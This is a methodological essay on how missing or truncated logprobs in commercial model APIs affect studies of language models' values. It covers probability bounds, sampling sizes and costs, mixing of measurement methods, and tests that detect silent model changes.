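Even an API that returns logprobs gives them for only a few tokens out of a vocabulary that may contain more than 100,000. This is top-k truncation. Suppose the API returns the k most probable tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ in descending order. The probability left for all other tokens is

R = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

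Any token t that isn't on the list then satisfies

p(t) ≤ min(pₖ, R)

The first limit holds because a token more probable than pₖ would have been on the list. The second holds because all the missing tokens have to share R. For example, if the least probable of five returned tokens has a probability of 2%, a missing token can have at most 2% when the remainder is 7%, and at most 0.5% when the remainder is 0.5%.

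If an API returns the k most probable tokens, a missing token can have a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), because each returned token is at least as probable as the missing one. This limit falls from about 17% with five returned tokens to 11% with eight and 5% with twenty.

The bound applies to a single token, but an option can have several tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space. If m of an option's tokens are missing, their total probability is at most the smaller of m · pₖ and R.

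The next table shows two invented readings from an API that returns five tokens. The first is for a question about how important family is, with options A to D. The second is for a question about whether voting should be compulsory, where A means yes and B means no.

| Returned token | Importance of family | Compulsory voting |
|---|---|---|
| First | "A", 96.4% | "This", 50% |
| Second | "B", 3.0% | "I", 20% |
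| Third | "C", 0.4% | "There", 12% |
| Fourth | "Family", 0.1% | "Compulsory", 8% |
| Fifth | "I", 0.06% | "B", 4% |
| Remainder | 0.04% | 6% |

In the family question, option D is missing, but its probability can't be more than 0.04%. After renormalising, A's share is 96.6% whether D has all of that 0.04% or none of it. Truncation is therefore harmless here for a researcher reporting how the model's answers divide.

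In the voting question, researchers can't recover the ratio between the two options. If A has only one spelling, its probability lies anywhere from 0% to 4%. B's renormalised share could then be anywhere from 50% to 100%, so the model might be evenly split or entirely opposed. If A has two missing spellings, it could have the full 6%, which would put it ahead of B. A researcher who treats the missing option as zero would report that the model puts 100% of the probability on opposing compulsory voting.

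Low coverage is already a reason to doubt the voting result, since the option letters hold at most 10% of the probability. But truncation can also matter when coverage is nearly perfect. In the family question, A is at least 2,410 times as probable as D, and the true ratio could be a million or more. The share of A is known almost exactly, but the list sets no upper limit on the log-odds between A and D. This is a problem for studies of rare choices, because a model that picks a harmful option once in 3,000 replies and one that picks it once in 3 million could produce the same truncated list.

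Researchers could sometimes recover a missing probability with a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number b to one token's logit. If this brings the missing token t onto the list, and r is another token with no added bias, then

log[p(t) / p(r)] = log[p′(t) / p′(r)] − b

where p′ is the probability after the change. Suppose a researcher adds 10 to D's logit in the family question, and the API now returns 41% for D and 57% for A. The formula puts D's original probability at about 0.003%. The method works only if the API accepts the setting and calculates its logprobs after adding the bias. xAI lists logit bias as unsupported.

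One user in the GPT-5.2 thread reported a request that returned only the logprob of the token the model had written, with no alternatives. If that token was "A" with a probability of 55%, the probability of "B" could be anything up to 45%. The bound based on pₖ doesn't apply, because a sampled token may not be the most probable one.

### Requests that an API won't accept

To compute a sequence score, a researcher needs the probability of each token in an answer they supply. xAI's older models return logprobs only for tokens in the model's own output, and OpenAI's logprobs parameter also applies to output text. If a model replies "Very important", the returned list might include "Not" as an alternative first token. It wouldn't show how probable "at all important" would have been after "Not", because the model didn't start its answer with "Not".

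Shen and colleagues score each survey option as a whole answer, and Song and colleagues score paragraphs of advice that they supply. Neither method can be run on an API that returns logprobs only for the model's own output. Asking the model to repeat a supplied answer doesn't help, because the logprobs would then measure how reliably it copies text.

The answer-prefix method is also restricted, because it needs an interface that continues a reply the researcher has begun, for instance with "My answer is". OpenAI's older Completions interface continues a given text, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't support it. In a chat interface that accepts only complete messages, the prefix becomes part of the question, and the model can begin its reply with other words.

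GPT-6 Astra supports structured outputs, which a researcher can use to restrict its answers to the listed options. The model then can't refuse, as with the restricted choice that Ahnert and colleagues tested.

Limits on sampling settings affect even studies that use only generated text. OpenAI's models accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Google's *Get started with Gemini 3* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse performance. Schmalbach reports in a blog post, citing Google's migration guide, that two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k the user sets.

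The default temperature of 1 is right for estimating an answer distribution, but a service that ignores a requested temperature without returning an error can mislead researchers. A researcher who requests temperature 0 may believe that the replies are greedy and treat the variation between them as noise in the system. Anyone who compares these replies with those of a model that does apply the setting would be comparing random draws with greedy answers.

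Hidden defaults could also keep unlikely answers from appearing. A user in the GPT-5.2 thread claimed that earlier OpenAI models accepted only a top-p of 0.98, though this is unconfirmed. If a model always replies with one letter, and gives 99% to A and 1% to B, a top-p of 0.98 removes B before sampling, so repeated calls would never show that B had any probability.

### Losing logprobs during a study

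Several Gemini users describe losing logprobs from one day to the next. In the thread about Gemini 3 and 3.1, the first user's code had worked until the day of the post, and a second user reported the same failure. According to a follow-up, logprobs had just stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user who had relied on them for almost a year says access came and went and moved between Google's two services. J_Kvt's later post, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs, fits this pattern of intermittent support.

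An API can also offer logprobs but limit requests for them too tightly for research. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit on such requests after three calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash. At that rate, asking 200 survey questions in four option orders each would take almost nine months.

It can be hard to tell whether a provider has withdrawn logprobs or the API has a fault. The user who started the OpenAI thread had been getting logprobs from GPT-5.2 until a few days earlier, and the new error message contained only advice to try again. Other users could still get logprobs with a slightly different request. A researcher in that position doesn't know whether to wait, rewrite the code or change the method.

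Changing the method partway through a study can create a false result. Suppose a study asks a model 100 questions about personal morality and then 100 about politics. The API stops returning logprobs after the first half, so the researcher samples ten replies to each political question instead. Rare answers often won't appear in ten replies, so their share will be recorded as zero. The model may then seem more decided about politics than about personal morality, even if its answers to both sets are equally spread out.

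Asking the questions in random order would prevent this error, because the missing logprobs would then affect both topics. Alternating between models would also help, as would collecting some sampled replies from the beginning. If the API stops returning logprobs, the researcher can still check how well the two methods matched on the questions that have both.

Once a provider removes logprobs, other researchers can't check a published distribution by querying the model again, whatever precautions the first team took. They can only reanalyse what that team saved, which is a good reason to store the complete list of returned tokens with the date and settings. If the team kept only the renormalised shares, nobody can later calculate the coverage or combine the spellings of an answer differently.

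### Hosted and self-run open weights

Open weights don't guarantee access to probabilities if someone else runs the model. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* lists 18 models, 12 of which returned no logprobs through OpenRouter. At least seven of those have downloadable weights (three sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen3).

| Open-weight model | Hosts | Logprobs |
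|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nebius, DeepInfra | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | Nebius, DeepInfra | No |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Nebius | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | Nebius | No |
| Qwen3 235B | Together, DeepInfra, Nebius | No |

Neither the company hosting a model nor the model's openness explains which models returned logprobs. Nebius and DeepInfra are both listed for Llama 3.3, which returned them, and for Gemma 3 27B, which didn't. Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B are both open, but the study read ratings from logprobs for the first and would have had to use ten samples for the second, so even a comparison within one open family can mix the two methods.

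A hosted model may also vary in ways that the user doesn't see. Some hosted versions of Gemma 3 27B store the model's numbers in 16 bits and others in 8 bits. The shorter format saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which slightly changes the probabilities. This is unlikely to affect a 95–5 split, but it could reverse a near tie. If OpenRouter sends some requests to one version and some to the other, the results come from a mixture of the two.

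Researchers who run a model's weights themselves can choose its version and keep it fixed. They can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, score any answer they supply and begin the reply with any prefix. They can also set the temperature and turn off truncation, and no provider can remove these options during the study.

The software may still need some setting up. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI* describes the options in Text Generation Inference, a program for running language models on a server. The server returns logprobs for output tokens if the request asks for details. To get logprobs for the prompt, which a researcher needs to score a supplied answer, the operator has to enable a separate option when starting the server. The server normally returns only the top few alternatives instead of the full set of logits. A researcher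 with the weights can get around this limit by switching to software that exposes every logit, which a user of a closed API can't do.

The main obstacle to running an open-weight model oneself is hardware. A model with 4 billion parameters fits on a single consumer graphics card, since it takes about 8 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Qwen3 235B takes about 470 GB at the same precision, or 235 GB at 8 bits, plus the memory needed to process a prompt. A small research group may have to rent several specialised processors to run a model that size, while a hosted version charges only for the tokens the group uses. The rental can be short for value questions, because reading first-token probabilities takes only one pass through the model per prompt.

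When researchers run a model themselves, the results describe its weights under their own settings. A company that offers the same model to the public may add a system prompt or filter some replies, in which case its users would get different answers. To learn what those users see, a researcher still has to sample from the company's service.

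## Whether repeated sampling can stand in for missing probabilities

Researchers sometimes leave closed models out of a study because the APIs don't return the probabilities their method needs. Shen and colleagues give this reason for testing only open models. Montero-Porras and colleagues also chose their models by access to logprobs, and ended up with four versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 and three open-weight models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter (an endpoint is one model served by one company) and found that only 164 of the 710 that responded returned logprobs.

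One of the three measures that Shen and colleagues compared, a count of sampled answers, needs only text, so it would have worked on closed models too. If the replies are independent and the temperature is 1, the share of replies that give an option is an unbiased estimate of how often the model chooses it. Researchers can therefore measure an answer distribution through a closed API, but sampling is less precise and more expensive than reading the probabilities directly, and it is worse at finding rare answers.

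### How many replies it takes

If a model chooses an option with probability p, the chance that the option never appears in N independent replies is (1 − p)ᴺ. Five replies therefore miss a 10% option 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. With two options, the temperature of 0.7 in Shen and colleagues' example reduces that 10% to about 4%, so five replies miss the option 81% of the time. Collecting more replies at 0.7 wouldn't recover the 10%, because the option's share of replies would settle at about 4%.

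Seeing an option once is easier than measuring its share. The 95% confidence interval for a share is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / N)

| Aim | Replies needed at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a 10% answer at least once | 29 |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1% answer at least once | 299 |
| 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% answer at least once | 2,995 |
| Measure a 50% share to within 5 points | 385 |
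| Measure a 10% share to within 2 points | 865 |
| Measure a 50% share to within 2 points | 2,401 |

In a small sample, a count of zero is weak evidence that a model rarely chooses an option. If none of ten replies chooses it, its true share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If none of 300 replies chooses it, that limit falls to 1%.

Suppose a researcher asks 200 survey questions in four option orders each, with prompts of 150 tokens and one-token replies. This takes 800 calls with logprobs, or 692,000 if the researcher instead samples 865 replies per prompt. At the prices that Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1 ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens), the logprobs would cost less than 40 cents and the samples about $320. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the samples would cost about $8,600. An open-weight reasoning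 model would need nearly as many replies, even though its logprobs are available. Researchers do work at this scale. Huang, for example, made over 1.35 million calls.

Logprobs from an API also vary a little between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the arithmetic, as can a switch to different hardware. Researchers should therefore measure each logprob several times, though this takes far fewer requests than sampling answers.

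Montero-Porras and colleagues argue that without logprobs they would have needed many noisy samples. Their shared-resource game has 31 possible amounts, and the main measure is how much pre-filling an amount raises its probability. With 400 replies for each version of the prompt, a researcher could estimate this rise to within about seven percentage points. The full game has 24 combinations of amount and wording, plus a version without a pre-filled amount, so this would take 10,000 short replies per model. Sampling would be noisier than reading logprobs, but still feasible.

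Recovering the whole distribution would be harder. If all 31 amounts were equally likely, a distribution estimated from 400 replies would be about 0.11 from the true one in total variation distance, compared with 0.03 for three equally likely options. But Montero-Porras and colleagues wouldn't have needed their cut-off for coverage if they had counted replies.

### Averages need fewer replies

Many value studies report averages over a whole questionnaire, which need far fewer replies per question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts. With n questions and K replies to each,

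variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Sampling more replies per question reduces only the within-question part of the variance. In Miller's example, each question is scored 0 or 1, and the model's probability of scoring 1 is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6.

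For a survey of 206 questions, the standard error of the model's average is 3.5 percentage points with one reply per question, 2.2 points with ten, and 2.0 points with exact probabilities. Ten replies per question are therefore almost as good as logprobs for estimating the average, though they give only a rough estimate for any single question.

This calculation treats the questions as a random sample of all the questions a researcher might have asked. If the researcher cares only about those 206 questions, exact probabilities have no error, and ten replies leave an error of about 0.9 points. Related questions carry less information than independent ones. For example, the 144 human rights scenarios in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* come in groups of six about the same right. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error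 on one reading test with many questions per passage.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the replies vary less, because this can bias the estimate. Suppose a model's probability of giving the permissive answer is spread evenly between a third and one across a set of questions. The true average is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so the average rises to 75%.

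Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, not just by their overall averages. If the models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across the 206 questions, and each model answers each question ten times, pairing the questions reduces the standard error of the difference from 3.1 points to 2.4. Replacing the samples with exact probabilities would reduce it further, to 2.0. In this example, a researcher without logprobs gains more from pairing the questions than they would from then obtaining the missing probabilities.

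### Different measurements for different models

Some studies read exact probabilities from the models that return them and sample answers from the rest. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* takes ten samples at temperature 1 when log-probabilities aren't available. This lets a study include more models, but it can make sampling noise look like a difference in values.

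Suppose four models would all split 70–30 on a question. A researcher reads the split from logprobs for two of them and samples ten answers from each of the other two. The logprobs give exactly 70% for both of the first two models. The sampled estimates are each off by 11 points on average, and by 20 points or more on about 30% of such questions. They also differ from each other by 16 points on average. A reader would therefore think that the sampled models held different views, although all four have the same split.

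Averaging over questions removes much of this noise. In the human rights study, if a model's ratings of each scenario had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the mean of ten samples would have a standard error of about 0.25 points for a single scenario. The standard error of the average over all 144 scenarios would be only about 0.02 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the large gaps between models' averages.

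Averaging doesn't help with measures of how decided a model is. A model that splits 90–10 on every question, sampled ten times on each, will give ten identical answers to about 35% of them, so it will look more dogmatic when sampled than when read from logprobs. Distances between distributions have a similar problem because they can't be negative. Noise tends to push them up instead of cancelling out, so a sampled model will tend to seem further from human survey answers than it is.

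A larger sample reduces these errors but not the mismatch between the two measures. Even with unlimited samples, results for the two groups of models could differ because only the written answers include replies that open with a preamble.

Sampling every model in the same way, including those that return logprobs, avoids mistaking a difference in method for a difference between models. Scherrer and colleagues did this with 28 open and closed models on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and 687 clear ones. Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios, but some had clear preferences, and GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with one another especially strongly. This agreement can't have come from using logprobs for some models and samples for others.

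Sampling every model the same way means that no model's estimate is noisier merely because its provider withholds logprobs, but small samples are still imprecise. If two identical models both have a 70–30 split between two answers, their estimates will differ by 16 percentage points on average after ten replies each. With 400 replies each, the average difference falls to under three points.

Where logprobs are available, researchers can use them to check repeated sampling. If an option's probability is 70% from the logprobs but it appears in only 62% of 200 sampled replies, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance. The researchers could then look for preambles, parser errors or a temperature setting that the API ignores. A close match gives some reason to trust the same sampling procedure on models without logprobs, though those models may behave differently.

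### The argument against comparing closed models

Even with large samples, someone could argue that closed models are a weak basis for comparing how model families interpret values. The argument has four premises:

1. Comparing values requires each model's answer distribution, and many closed APIs withhold the probabilities.
2. How a model interprets a value shows in its reasoning, which many providers hide.
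3. Developers of closed models don't release the base model, so outsiders can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.
4. Providers can change a model without telling anyone, so the results may describe a system that no longer exists.

The conclusion is that a measured difference between two closed families can't be traced to how each one interprets values.

The missing probabilities are the easiest problem to solve. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI using only their written replies. The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities.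 Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price on grounds of equity, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Zhang and colleagues scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour of it). In more than 70,000 scenarios, some models favoured a value that others opposed. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok to emotional depth. Other values, such as social equity, showed no clear pattern by company.

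With so many scenarios, these averages would have little sampling error even if each model answered each request only once. The scoring is a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they took their list of values from Claude's conversations and mostly used Claude models as judges, which could bias the results for one of the families. Refusals may also explain part of the pattern, since Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others and a judge could score a refusal as strong support for a protective value.

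The count of disagreements between models also needs a baseline, because the same model can give different replies to the same question. Asking each model a subset of the questions twice would show how many of the apparent disagreements may be ordinary variation within one model.

Repeated sampling averages over a model's chains of reasoning, so hidden reasoning is less of a problem for comparing choices than for explaining them. For example, two models might both reject video surveillance, one on the grounds that privacy is a right and the other on the grounds that surveillance may not prevent crime. A researcher can test for this difference without seeing the reasoning by adding to the scenario that the cameras have halved the crime rate. If only the second model changes its answer, the two models probably had different reasons.

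The pattern of a model's choices can also be informative. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied a test of rational choice to the answers of 39 models. Seven passed, three of them closed and four open-weight. Such a test needs no token probabilities or reasoning text.

The lack of a base model is harder to get around, but it rules out only some conclusions. Researchers can compare Claude and GPT as users meet them without knowing how either model behaved before post-training, but they can't say whether a difference comes from the pretraining data or from what the developer did later. Zhang and colleagues concede the same about their own results. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, whose developer published checkpoints from each stage of training, researchers can ask the same value questions before and after every stage, which repeated sampling from a closed API doesn't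 allow.

### Detecting a changed model

Unannounced changes to a model's service are a problem for repeated sampling. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. If a researcher had tested Claude during those weeks and GPT afterwards, the faults might have caused part of any difference between the two models' answers.

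In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues built a test for such changes. It sends an endpoint the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the logprobs. The researcher collects a set of these readings at each of two times, averages each token's logprob within each set and measures how far apart the averages are. The researcher then shuffles the readings between the two sets many times. If shuffling rarely produces a gap as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed. In laboratory tests, the test could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

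They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Dividing the changes by the time each endpoint was under observation gives a fairer comparison:

| Who served the model | Endpoints | Combined monitoring time | Suspected changes | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and xAI | 33 | 9.7 years | 1 | 0.1 |
| The other eight providers | 156 | 33.1 years | 36 | 1.1 |

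The other providers mostly hosted open-weight models. Silent changes therefore seem to be a risk with any hosted model, whether or not its weights are public. Only researchers who run the weights themselves avoid this risk. But the test requires logprobs, so it couldn't monitor Claude, and the good record of OpenAI's endpoints is not evidence about Anthropic's.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. For example, two tokens with equal logits each have a probability of 50%. If one logit then rises by 0.05, that token's probability becomes 51% at temperature 1 but 99% at temperature 0.01. If one token had already been well ahead,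 the same change would barely affect its probability at either temperature.

The researchers find such prompts by sending many one-token inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different outputs. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times as a reference and three times at each later check. They found at least one usable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A value study that collected answers before and after the switch would have combined two models' answers under one name.

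The test may be least useful for the newest closed models. Chauvin and colleagues left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, a limit that excludes most flagship models. The test also failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning, because it requires the first token the model writes. GPT-6 Astra always reasons and doesn't accept a temperature setting, so the current version of the test probably can't be used on it.

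If a model is almost evenly split between "yes" and "no" on a question about euthanasia, a trivial software update could change its consistent answer at temperature 0 from "yes" to "no". At temperature 1, the same update might change the share of "yes" answers by only one percentage point. This gives researchers comparing models over time another reason to sample at temperature 1.

An alarm from either test shows that something changed, but not whether it affected the model's values, so the researcher still has to repeat some of the value questions. With 200 replies before the alarm and 200 after it, a shift of less than about ten percentage points on an evenly split question can't be distinguished from chance. The researcher should therefore repeat a few dozen questions and compare the averages. If the answers have changed, the two periods should be reported separately. The earlier model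 may no longer be available to test, which is a lasting disadvantage compared with models whose weights anyone can store.

### What a study of open-weight models alone leaves out

Testing only open-weight models would avoid all these problems, but it couldn't show what moral advice users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive. These assistants are among the most widely used, and they run mainly on closed models.

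Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones. Scherrer and colleagues found patterns of agreement within each group. Their models date from 2023, so the grouping may have changed, but a study of the open models alone would have missed the strong agreement among the leading commercial models. In the human rights study, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted a system prompt telling it to defend government authority, averaging 2.4 out of 5, while Gemma 3 27B, an open model, came close to 5.

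Choosing models by whether they return logprobs also means that the selection changes whenever a provider changes its API. Two studies that apply the same rule a year apart could reach different conclusions about "language models" simply because they tested different ones.
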